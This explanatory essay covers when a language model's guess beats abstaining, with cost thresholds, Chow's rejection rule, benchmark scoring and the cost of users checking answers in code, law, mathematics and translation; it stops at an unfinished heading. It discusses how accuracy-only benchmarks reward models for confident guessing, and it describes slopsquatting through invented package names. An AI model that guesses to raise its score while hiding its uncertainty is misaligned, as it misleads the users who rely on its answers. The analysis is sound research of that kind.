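# How the cost of checking determines the value of a language model's guess

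## When a guess beats "I don't know" if no one checks

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text in reply to a question or an instruction. It can answer almost any question fluently, even when its training left it little to go on. In those cases it can give its best guess or answer "I don't know", and developers have some control over which it does. The better choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how much harm a wrong answer would do, what other ways the user has of finding out, and how easily the user can test the answer before relying on it.

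Suppose a language model has an answer that is 70% likely to be right. One user is trying to recall the title of a film seen years ago and remembers only the plot and one of the actors. Another manages an old building and wants the weight limit of its lift, which a signwriter will paint on the wall of the car that afternoon. Most people would presumably want the model's guess about the film, but would rather hear "I don't know" about the lift. The guess is equally likely to be right in both cases, so the difference must come from what happens to the user afterwards.

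### Terms and quantities

Here, a *guess* is an answer whose chance of being right is well short of certain, and *abstention* is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The model's *confidence*, p, is the probability that the answer is right. In practice p must be estimated, and the estimates are *calibrated* when answers given 70% turn out right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech that appeared in a version in *Nature* in 2026, compares this with weather forecasting, where it rains on about 30% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance. The preprint reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.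 According to the preprint, later stages of training may make a model less calibrated.

The *fallback* is what the user does without the guess: search, work it out, ask someone, or give up. The *saving*, s, is how much better off the user is with a correct answer than with the fallback. The *wrong-answer loss*, M, is how much worse off the user is acting on a wrong answer than on the right one. Both s and M can be in any unit, such as minutes or money, as long as it is the same one.

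Compared with having the right answer, a user is worse off by M after acting on a wrong answer and by s after hearing "I don't know". Acting on a wrong answer is therefore worse than getting no answer by M − s.

### The rule

Take a user who acts on whatever answer the model gives. If the model answers, the user loses nothing when the answer is right and M when it is wrong, which comes to an average loss of (1 − p) × M. If the model abstains, the user falls back and loses s for certain. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when

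(1 − p) × M ≤ s,

and dividing by M and rearranging gives

p ≥ t, where t = 1 − s/M.

The *threshold*, t, is the confidence above which answering serves the user better than abstaining.

Suppose a traveller asks which terminal a flight leaves from. Calling the airline would take ten minutes, and going to the wrong terminal would lose them a hundred, so s = 10, M = 100, and the confidence threshold is t = 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. At 95% confidence, answering loses five minutes on average, compared with ten for calling, so the model should answer. At 80% confidence, answering loses twenty minutes on average, so the model should abstain even though its answer is probably right.

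Suppose that finding the film's title another way takes ten minutes, and that a wrong title wastes those ten minutes plus five spent on the wrong film. Then s = 10, M = 15 and t = 1/3, so a guess with a 70% chance of being right is well worth giving. For the lift, suppose that ringing the manufacturer also takes ten minutes, and that the loss from a wrong limit, averaged over harmless and dangerous errors, is equivalent to 100,000 minutes. Then t = 0.9999. The saving is the same in both cases, so the difference in t comes entirely from M.

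A threshold that high is hard to use. Testing whether a model is calibrated at 99.99% confidence would take tens of thousands of answers given at that confidence, because only one in ten thousand should be wrong. Few people asking about a lift could know that the model had met the threshold, so the sensible policy is to abstain and refer the manager to the manufacturer.

Teachers and test designers usually write the rule in another form. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, and subtract L points for an error, so answering raises the expected score when p is above L/(1 + L). The two forms are equivalent. Compared with the fallback, a right answer gains s and a wrong one loses M − s, so the penalty per unit of gain is L = (M − s)/s = M/s − 1. Then 1 + L = M/s, and L/(1 + L) = 1 − s/M. For the traveller, L is 90/10 = 9, so the threshold is 9/10 = 0.9, as before.

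The form with s and M has the advantage that the fallback affects only s. If the airline's telephone line is closed and finding out would take forty minutes, s rises to 40, M stays at 100, and the threshold drops to 0.6, so some answers that were too risky during office hours become worth giving. In the other notation, the same change alters both the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one. If the fallback is so poor that a wrong answer leaves the user no worse off than no answer, then M is no larger than s, the threshold is zero or below, and any guess is at least as good as no answer.

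The rule compares averages, so it suits a developer setting a policy for many thousands of questions better than a person facing one. Someone who could not recover from a particular loss has to count it in M at more than its average size. The rule also treats the model's answer as fixed, but a model can often give a vaguer one. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The vaguer answer has a higher p and, for most purposes, a smaller s, so it needs its own threshold.

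### Chow's rejection rule

The rule is much older than language models. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation was working on machines that read printed characters from documents such as cheques. Worn type and noise in the device left some characters ambiguous. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading as a statistical decision in which the machine could also reject a character. The designer assigns a cost to each outcome (correct recognition, error or rejection) and builds the system that minimizes the expected cost. If correct recognition has a cost of zero, an error a cost of M and a rejection a cost of s, the result is the inequality from the previous section.

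Chow (1970) returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which gives an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. For two classes, Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, reject whenever the probability of the likelier class falls below a threshold, whose best value depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. That threshold never needs to be lower than one half, because the likelier of two classes always has a probability of at least one half. With an open question, a model's most likely answer, such as a film title, may have a probability of only 20%, so the useful thresholds range from zero to one.

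The formulas in Hellman and Raviv's paper imply a relation between errors and rejections that also explains why the threshold sits where it does. If the threshold rises slightly above t, the system withholds additional answers with a confidence of about t, and a share 1 − t of them would have been wrong. At t = 0.9, a hundred more abstentions prevent about ten errors and forgo about ninety right answers. With the traveller's numbers, the ten errors would have lost 10 × 100 = 1,000 minutes and the hundred telephone calls take 100 × 10 = 1,000 minutes, so moving the threshold either way gains nothing. A lower threshold would let through errors that lose more time than the telephone calls would have taken.

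To apply the rule, a system only needs to know whether its confidence is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for a rejection is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, so s/M = 0.2 and the system should predict only when its probability of being right exceeds 0.8. The decision is the same whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration can therefore be much less precise when the threshold is known in advance. A system that may face any threshold, from the film's to the lift's, still needs accurate confidence across the whole scale.

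Later work has mostly described the same choice in terms of accuracy and coverage, the share of cases on which the system makes a prediction. A system can raise its accuracy by predicting only where it is most confident, but this lowers its coverage. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls a system inadequate for practical use if it nearly always predicts but is often wrong, or if it is nearly always right but rarely predicts. The right balance between accuracy and coverage depends on s and M. Designers of machines like Chow's could work out that balance because they knew what the machine was for and could estimate the cost of a misread cheque. A chatbot's developer lacks this information, since the next question could come from a film enthusiast or a building manager.

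### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Developers measure their models mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess because of the usual scoring method. A model can be unsure because some facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, follow no pattern, so it can learn them only by seeing them in its training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in that text appear exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the usual scoring discourages abstaining.

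Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A right answer scores one point more than a blank, so s = 1, and one point more than a wrong answer, so M = 1. The threshold is 1 − 1/1 = 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that on any benchmark with all-or-nothing marks, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. This is because some answer always has a chance of scoring and a blank has none. A model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday will be right about once in 365 times, and over thousands of questions it will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know".

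The preprint reviews ten well-known benchmarks. Nine of them, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (academic questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), use all-or-nothing grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from one to ten, and its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a passable answer with invented facts.

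A post accompanying OpenAI's preprint *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone. The table below converts these percentages to points per hundred questions at four thresholds and includes a model that always abstains for comparison.

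| Threshold t | Penalty per error L | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −651 | −212 | 0 |

o4-mini's lead disappears once the threshold passes about 4%, so it was the better model only for a user for whom a wrong answer is barely worse than no answer. At a threshold of one half, both models do worse than one that never answers. These scores are unfairly harsh, since neither model was told of a penalty and either might have abstained more if it had been. The models also differ in more than their readiness to guess, but o4-mini attempted 51 more questions in every hundred and got two more right, which is close to what blind guessing would produce.

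The proof shows which behaviour scores best on a test. The preprint also claims that benchmarks have in fact made models guess, and it supports this with its review of benchmarks and a comparison with students in exams, rather than with an experiment that changes the scoring and retrains a model. According to OpenAI's post, evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause the errors. The claim that benchmarks have made models guess is plausible, given how much developers care about benchmark results, but it is less well supported than the proof's result.

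Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the confidence threshold in their instructions. For example, a benchmark could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because an error loses nine points and "I don't know" loses none. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which is the earlier formula rearranged. (For t = 0.75, the preprint lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams have long done something similar, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. If the threshold is stated, one model can be best at every setting, whereas without it a cautious model wins under some penalties and a bold one under others.

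The preprint mostly leaves open which threshold to state. It says the penalty should ideally reflect the harm that errors are likely to do, but judges this impractical because the harm is "specific to the problem, the target application, and the user group". That is reasonable for a benchmark, since a somewhat arbitrary threshold still tests whether a model can tell a strong answer from a weak one. It doesn't help a user with a real question, because nobody has told the model how much harm a wrong film title or a wrong weight limit for a lift would do. A single default threshold would have to be far too strict for the film or far too lax for the lift.

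### What the rule leaves out

Everything so far has assumed that users act on whatever answer the model gives, but they can also ignore a guess, or check it before deciding whether to trust it. The user who wants the film can search for the title and see within seconds, from the poster and cast, whether it is the right one. If it is wrong, the user loses those few seconds and has to use the fallback, but doesn't spend the evening on the wrong film. The manager may be able to compare the weight limit with the maker's plate inside the lift. If the plate is gone, the manager can't tell a wrong number from a right one until an engineer tests the lift or somebody overloads it. Users suffer the loss M only from wrong answers they don't catch, so the confidence at which a guess is worth giving also depends on the cost of checking and on the share of wrong answers that checking exposes.

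## What a check costs and which errors it catches

The *checking cost*, c, is the time, money and attention a user needs to test an answer before using it. The *catch rate*, k, is the share of wrong answers that the test exposes. A *silent error* is a wrong answer that the test misses and the user acts on without anyone noticing at the time. If a model gives 100 wrong film titles and checking the poster and cast exposes 98 of them, k is 0.98. The two silent errors probably share an actor and a similar plot with the right film.

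Both quantities belong to a particular check, so the same answer can have several values of each. The building manager could compare the model's number with the plate in the lift, ring the manufacturer or hire an engineer. A check that costs more doesn't necessarily catch more:

| | Catches most wrong answers | Misses many wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check | Comparing a film title with the poster and cast | Counting the digits of a phone number |
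| Expensive check | Hiring an engineer to test a lift | Reading a long contract without legal training |

Checking the length of a phone number won't catch two swapped digits. A reader without legal training can spend an evening on a contract and still miss a clause that a court would refuse to enforce.

### Recomputing, quick tests and plausibility

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what language models do with answers from outside sources such as a calculator or a user. In one example, the calculator gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, but the right answer is 127.

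The user can check the answer by redoing the whole sum. This exposes every wrong answer if the user makes no slip, but it takes as much work as doing the sum without the calculator. It is quicker to check only the last digit. Since 4 × 8 ends in 2, and 2 + 5 is 7, the answer must end in 7, so 138 fails but 137 passes. The user can also check whether the number is about the right size. The answer should be a little over 100, so 1,270 fails, while 137 and 138 both pass.

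Kawada and Kellis call a test like checking the last digit a *certificate*. It takes less work than computing the answer, and every right answer passes it, so any answer that fails is wrong, though a wrong answer can also pass. They define the test's *completeness* as the share of a source's wrong answers that it rejects, which is the catch rate k.

A check's catch rate depends on the source of the errors. If wrong answers ended in random digits, the last-digit test would catch about nine in ten. But someone who forgets to carry the 3 in 4 × 28 gets 82, and then a final answer of 97, which still has the correct last digit, 7. If a source makes only this kind of mistake, the test catches nothing. A catch rate measured on one model's errors may therefore not hold for another model.

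The preprint lists the quick tests available in eight fields, with what each one misses. Four of them show how much the tests differ.

| Task | Quick test | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sums and products | Last digit | Those that are off by a multiple of ten |
| Physics problems | Sign, and conservation laws | Any wrong value with the right sign |
| Reverse complement of a DNA sequence (the opposite strand, read backwards) | Length, and number of each base | The right bases in the wrong order |
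| Systems of linear equations | Put the values back into the equations | None, if the system has only one solution |

The DNA test accepts an opposite strand that the solver forgot to reverse, which is an easy mistake to make. The test for linear equations is quick and catches every wrong answer. A small change in the task can also remove a test. There is no quick way to find the last digit of an exact division, so Kawada and Kellis used division as a control.

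Their experiments also suggest where a plausibility check is weakest. Over more than ten million trials with twelve models, they measured the probability each model gave an answer before anyone proposed it. Models were more likely to adopt a proposed answer if they had already given it a high probability, and more likely to adopt a wrong answer if it was the kind they tended to produce themselves. The study didn't test people, but if people behave similarly, a plausibility check is least likely to catch the mistakes that the checker would have made. For example, someone who half believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia probably won't question a model that names Sydney. Users are also poorly placed to judge plausibility because they mostly ask about things they don't know.

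A check also has to affect what happens next. In one set of puzzles, an answer had to satisfy a list of logical conditions. After models correctly rejected an answer when asked to judge it, they still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when they had to solve the puzzle.

### Where the cost goes

The cost of a check has up to four parts: reading the answer, finding evidence, judging the evidence and repairing what fails.

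Reading the answer is a small part of checking a film title but a large part of checking a report. Wei (2025) observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Each statement needs its own evidence, so longer essays take longer to check.

A model can sometimes make the evidence for its answer almost effortless to find. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a system that answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence that gives his birthplace in a passage from a trusted source. The user can check the answer by reading that sentence. The paper contrasts this with a system that classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, about impressive special effects and an engaging theme. The review ends by calling the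 film terrible, but the user has to read all of it to find that out. The highlights therefore don't make the classification easier to check, since reading the review was the original task.

Suppose a student wants to check a statistic that a model attributes to a government report. Reading the answer takes ten seconds, finding the report takes five minutes, and confirming that the figure covers the right year and population takes two minutes. A link to the right page saves most of the five minutes, but the student still needs the two minutes to confirm the figure, and that step would show if it is for a different year.

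Repair applies only to answers that fail. When an error message identifies the faulty line of a program, the programmer may fix it in a minute and keep the rest. When a weight limit is wrong, there is nothing to fix, so the manager calls the manufacturer. The saving s already accounts for that fallback, so c should include repair only when the user fixes the answer and keeps it.

### Difficulty, stakes and checking in principle

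The answer to a hard question can be easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but multiplying 89 by 97 takes a few seconds. With much larger numbers, the search becomes practically impossible while the check still takes a split second. Internet security depends on this difference, as Cook (2024) explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Cook, a consultant, concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable if its solutions are far easier to verify than to generate.

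How easy an answer is to check also depends on its form. A user can check two proposed factors of 8,633 by multiplying them. But if a model wrongly claims that the number is prime, the user has to search for factors to find the error.

Wei sorts tasks by how the effort of verifying compares with the effort of solving:

- Verifying is much easier for a sudoku, or for questions that need a search through hundreds of websites but have an answer that the user can look up directly.
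- The two take about the same effort when adding two 900-digit numbers, or with some data-processing programs, where following someone else's code takes as long as writing it.
- Verifying is harder for many scientific hypotheses. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does much the same for a program. Somebody has to write the key or the tests, but that effort is spread over every answer they are used to check.

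Wei is mainly interested in training, and his "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Two of the five properties he lists as making a task verifiable resemble c and k, namely that a check should take seconds and that its result should closely track the quality of the solution. But a user's alternative to the model isn't always solving the task. If the solution to yesterday's sudoku is on the next page of the newspaper, s is close to zero, and a model's solution is worth little however easy it is to check. Someone who can't remember an actor's name may have no way to work it out, so s can be large even though the question is trivial for other people.

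The stakes are also separate from c and k. Reading the maker's plate takes the same few seconds in a passenger lift as in a laundry lift, though M is much larger for the passenger lift. High stakes may make a user willing to spend more on a better check, but they don't make the existing one easier or more thorough.

Finally, a user may be unable to check an answer in time, even if someone else could later. An engineer could test the lift next week, but the signwriter comes today. The user may also lack the knowledge to check. Fok and Weld point out that even tracing a path through a maze requires the checker to know what makes a path valid. For some questions, such as whether a particular defendant will reoffend, nobody can check the answer before the decision is due.

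### Why checking makes advice useful

Fok and Weld wanted to explain why studies of AI advice had produced mixed results. Many researchers had expected people to make better decisions if the system explained its recommendations. Fok and Weld test for *complementary performance*, which means that a person working with the system does better than either would alone. They argue that explanations help achieve this only to the extent that they let the person verify the recommendation.

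Fok and Weld's main example is a maze, where the system has to say whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. If it only answers "yes", the user can either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the user can trace it and accept the answer if the path is valid. A path that runs through a wall doesn't show that no other path exists, so the user still has to solve the maze in that case. When the user wants the nearest of three exits, Fok and Weld expect that a path to the recommended exit alone wouldn't help much, but the shortest paths to all three would.

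Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation didn't allow verification and the human-AI team didn't outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and the team outperformed both. In the other three, the team outperformed both without a verifiable explanation, but it also did so when people saw only recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, and the studies differed in many other ways. An experiment that varied only the cost of checking would be stronger evidence.

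One of their numerical examples shows how far a good check can compensate for a poor model. In an image-classification task, Blake is right 50% of the time alone, Avery 80% and the system only 10%. Both people can always tell whether the system is right, so k = 1. They accept its right answers and classify the remaining images themselves. Blake's accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, and Avery's to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. But the example leaves out c. For every 100 images, Avery checks 100 suggestions to gain two right answers and avoid classifying ten images, which is worthwhile only if each check is very quick.

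Advice can still be useful when the user can't check it. If a system is much more accurate than the user, following its advice improves the user's results, as Fok and Weld acknowledge. But the user can't catch the system's errors.

### Before use, after use or never

Economists have studied a similar problem in shopping. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished *search qualities*, which a buyer can judge by inspection before buying, from *experience qualities*, which become clear only afterwards. His *Advertising as Information* (1974) gives the style of a dress and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as examples. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them.

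Repairs are a typical credence good. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a customer whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed the new engine or only an adjustment. A taxi passenger new to the city can't be sure the driver took the shortest route.

Answers from a language model fall into the same classes. The film title is a search good, because the user can recognize the film before watching it. A recipe is more like the tuna, because the user may spot a gross mistake by reading it but has to cook it to learn whether it tastes good. Advice on preventing a disease is a credence good for most people, since someone who stays healthy can't know whether the advice was responsible. Advice that works can also be a credence good. If a model tells a user to reinstall the operating system and the computer then runs properly, the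 user won't learn that changing one setting would have been enough.

Users still have some protection when an answer is an experience good. Nelson argued that buyers' main control over a brand of tuna is whether they buy it again, and a user whose dinner failed can likewise stop asking for recipes. That protects them from later bad answers, but for the current one only the catch rate before use matters, and it may be close to zero. Search goods also impose a cost. Nelson noted that shoppers pay to travel to the shop before they discover that an advertisement exaggerated, so a seller can profit from exaggerating by up to the cost of the trip. Similarly, a wrong answer still costs the user c even if they catch it.

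Which class a good falls into depends partly on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may differ from their patients in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if some people can judge a recommendation that others have to take on trust. Customers who ask a mechanic to put the old part in the boot can at least see that he replaced it, and if they know enough about cars they can also see whether it was worn out.

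### Code

A program is unusually easy to check because the user can run it. Some developers lost confidence in language models after a model called functions or software libraries that didn't exist. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) replies that these are the least harmful errors a model can make, because they cause an error message as soon as the code runs. Some systems run their own code and use the error message to correct the mistake without help. An invented fact in prose causes no error message. Willison sees the real risk in mistakes that the compiler or interpreter doesn't catch, which he says happen all the time. He doesn't think code review or automated tests can prove a program right, and he advises developers to run the program themselves and watch what it does.

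Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the "Least Dangerous"—Exactly*, accepts all of this for the sake of argument but reaches the opposite conclusion about confidence. Krycho argues that a model that makes mistakes a machine could detect without running the program will certainly make subtler ones too, so developers are right to lose confidence.

Willison and Krycho agree about the catch rate but disagree about what caught errors imply about uncaught ones. Suppose a model writes a hundred programs, of which 20 call an invented function and another 10 run smoothly but calculate something wrongly. Running them exposes 20 of the 30 faulty programs, so the catch rate k is two thirds and 10 silent errors remain. Suppose the next model invents no functions but makes the same 10 calculation mistakes. The share of correct programs rises from 70% to 90% and k drops to zero, but there are still 10 silent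 errors. Willison is right that the 20 invented functions did little harm. Krycho's inference depends on whether models that invent many functions also make many silent errors. That seems likely, but neither writer offers a count.

Automated tests raise k above what a single run achieves, as long as someone thought of the right cases. Keles, a blogger, points out that tests check only the facts a person chose to state, and that two people are unlikely to write the same tests for the same system. A payroll program may pass every test for months of 30 and 31 days and still fail on 29 February. If one model writes both the program and its tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding of the task.

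People also disagree about how long it takes to review code. Willison says that people who find it quicker to write a program than to review one haven't practised reading other people's code enough. Wei thinks the two take equally long for some programs. Both may be right, since practice lowers c, but a short script without tests may still take as long to review as to write.

Invented package names are an exception to Willison's rule. A package is a bundle of code that a programmer installs from a public registry, often with a single command. If a model invents a name that nobody has registered, the installation fails and the error is obvious. But in many registries anyone can register an unused name. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one and fill it with malicious code, which security researchers call slopsquatting. The installation then succeeds, so it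 no longer exposes the error, and it can do damage because installing a package can run code from it. The programmer has to look up who published the package and how long it has existed, which takes more work and is less conclusive.

### Legal citations

A lawyer who asks a model for precedents gets a list of case names, each with a claim about what the court decided. Looking up a name in a legal database takes perhaps a minute and exposes nearly every invented case, but it doesn't catch errors where the case is real and the court decided something else. To find those, the lawyer has to read the decision, work out whether the relevant passage was part of the ruling or a remark in passing, and make sure no higher court has overturned it. That may take half an hour per case and requires legal training.

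Suppose a list of ten citations contains one invented case and one real case that doesn't support the point. Looking up the names takes ten minutes and exposes the invented case, so it catches half the errors (k = 0.5). Reading all ten decisions takes five hours and probably exposes both. A sensible lawyer would look up the names, but ten successful look-ups can feel like a full check even though they don't show whether the cases support the point.

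Asking the model whether its own answer is correct is an even quicker check, taking only seconds, but it catches far fewer errors because the reply comes from the same source as the error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. The judge fined the lawyers.

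A model may also report that no court has ever ruled on a question. This claim, like the claim that a number has no factors, gives the lawyer nothing to look up, so the only way to check it is to repeat the search.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has some of the best checks and some of the worst. Cook's example is a differential equation, which relates an unknown function to its own rate of change. Courses teach many techniques for guessing a solution, but the source of a guess hardly matters, because anyone who can differentiate can put the guess into the equation and see whether it fits. This check catches every function that isn't a solution, but it doesn't show whether the model has missed other solutions.

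A general claim is harder to test. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. Someone who tried only those values might conclude that it always does, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Trying examples is a quick test in Kawada and Kellis's sense. One failure refutes the claim, but the user needs a proof to establish it, however many examples succeed.

Only a specialist can check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. Checking a long proof can take weeks, and even careful readers miss gaps. Like the code that Willison describes, a model's proof may look tidy and read well even if it is wrong.

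Proof assistants such as Lean accept a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This takes the reader almost no effort and catches practically all errors of reasoning. Most of the work is in translating the proof into the formal language, which someone has to do beforehand. *Trusting the Verifier*, from TPTP, a project that collects test problems for theorem-proving software, says it matters more that a verifier is complete, meaning it finds every fault, than that it is sound, meaning it finds only faults. It also recommends relying on a weak system that checks only small steps, because a simple checker is easier to trust.

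Even a perfect proof assistant checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what the author intended. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction can be formally correct but different from the one in the paper's introduction. The reader therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, which is much less work than reading the proof but requires knowing both the mathematics and the formal language.

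### A translation the user cannot read

Suppose a tenant who speaks no German has a model translate a letter to a German landlord. The tenant can compare the names, dates and amounts in the two versions, which takes a minute and catches most errors in them, but can't check the rest of the letter.

The obvious next step is to have a model translate the letter back into English. This takes seconds and should reveal a missing paragraph or a badly mistranslated sentence. But translating back can hide some errors. German has a formal and an informal word for "you", while English has only one. If the letter addresses the landlord with the informal *du*, the English version will still read "you", so k is zero for this kind of mistake. The model might also have translated "bank" in "the bank is closed on Monday" as *Ufer*, the bank of a river, which could become "bank" again in English. Using the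 same model in both directions increases the risk if it is as likely to accept its own kind of mistake as the models in Kawada and Kellis's experiments were.

A friend who reads German would notice both errors in a minute, so for a tenant with such a friend, c is a small favour and k is high. A tenant without one can pay a translator to review the letter, but a careful review may cost nearly as much as the fallback, a translation. Sending the letter is unlikely to reveal both errors. The landlord's reply will probably show whether the date is wrong, but if the tone is wrong, the landlord may think the tenant rude and say nothing.

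## How the chance to check changes the threshold

The owner of a washing machine asks a model for the part number of a new filter. Finding the number without the model takes ten minutes of searching through diagrams. Ordering the wrong part wastes a hundred minutes on returning it and doing laundry elsewhere. Here s = 10 and M = 100, as for the traveller, so if the owner orders whatever part the model names, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

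But suppose the manufacturer's website has a page for each part that lists the machines it fits. Typing in the part number the model gave takes a minute, and if the owner's machine isn't on the list, the number is wrong. The owner can now ignore the answer and search the diagrams, check it and order only if the machine is listed, or trust it and order straight away.

### The two cutoffs

For simplicity, we measure each option against the fallback, so ignoring the answer is worth zero. We also assume for now that the check catches every wrong answer and never rejects a right one.

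- If the owner checks, a right answer saves s and a wrong one saves nothing, because the owner discovers the error and goes back to the diagrams. The check costs c either way, so this option is worth ps − c on average.
- If the owner trusts the answer, a right one saves s and a wrong one leaves the owner worse off than the fallback by M − s. This option is worth ps − (1 − p)(M − s).

Checking is at least as good as ignoring when ps − c is zero or more, which means

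p ≥ c/s.

To compare trusting with checking, drop the ps that both values contain. Checking then costs c for certain, while trusting costs (1 − p)(M − s) on average, so trusting is at least as good when

p ≥ 1 − c/(M − s).

For the filter, c = 1, so the first cutoff is 1/10 = 0.1 and the second is 1 − 1/90, or about 0.989. The table gives the value of each option in minutes saved compared with searching the diagrams.

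| Confidence p | Ignore | Check | Trust | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −0.5 | −85 | Ignore |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | −40 | Check |
| 70% | 0 | 6 | −20 | Check |
| 95% | 0 | 8.5 | 5 | Check |
| 99% | 0 | 8.9 | 9 | Trust |

The model's answer helps the owner whenever using it, with or without checking it, beats the fallback, so the threshold for answering falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A model that kept the 0.9 threshold would withhold every part number with a 10% to 90% chance of being right, although a number with a 70% chance would have saved this owner six minutes on average.

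The first cutoff doesn't depend on M. If the check is perfect, an owner who checks never acts on a wrong number, so it doesn't matter whether the wrong filter would waste a hundred minutes or a thousand. M affects only the second cutoff, above which the owner can skip the check. If M were 1,000, the owner should keep checking up to a confidence of 99.9%.

### The same bands in research and medicine

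In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) derives the same three bands from a model of scientists reading research papers. Authors differ in reputation, which Kuhle defines as the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Using a correct result gains the reader V, and using an incorrect one does damage D. The reader can ignore a paper, verify it at cost c, or trust it. If c is low enough, readers ignore authors whose reputation is below c/V, verify those between c/V and 1 − c/D, and trust the rest. V corresponds to the saving s and D to M − s, so these are the cutoffs derived above. Kuhle also reads the rule as a journal's editorial policy, in which the editor rejects papers in the bottom band, sends those in the middle to referees, and accepts those at the top on reputation. The preprint is purely theoretical and gives no evidence that readers behave this way.

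Kuhle's model also shows where the checking band ends. As c rises, the lower cutoff rises and the upper one falls, and they meet when

c/s = 1 − c/(M − s), which gives c = s(1 − s/M).

For the filter, checking stops being useful when it takes 10 × 0.9 = 9 minutes. Both cutoffs are then 90%, the same as the threshold without a check. If checking takes longer, the owner should ignore answers below 90% and trust those above it. Each extra minute of checking raises the lower cutoff by ten percentage points and lowers the upper one by only about one, so a five-minute check is worth making for answers between 50% and 94%.

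Doctors have had a version of this rule for much longer. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, consider a doctor who suspects a disease and can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing. They show that the doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing threshold", treat without testing if it is above a "test-treatment threshold", and test if it is between the two. Their thresholds also depend on the test's reliability and its risks to the patient. Checking a website that lists washing machines poses no such risk, but the website can be unreliable.

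### When checking is no easier than finding out

If checking takes as long as the fallback, c = s and the lower cutoff is 1, so a guess that has to be checked never helps. For example, if a manager asks a model for a lift's weight limit, both the check and the fallback are to read the maker's plate in the lift, so the manager gains nothing from the model's answer.

The filter is different because checking a guessed part number takes one step, while finding the number without a guess takes many. The threshold depends on the ratio c/s, so a slow check can be worthwhile if the fallback is even slower. If an engineer would need 40 hours to find a fault but can test any proposed diagnosis in one hour, a diagnosis with a one-in-forty chance of being right is just worth testing.

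Even a check that takes somewhat less time than the fallback may be of no use. An eight-and-a-half-minute check on the filter would raise the lower cutoff to 0.85, so checking would be the best option only for answers that are between 85% and about 91% likely to be right.

### Checks that miss errors

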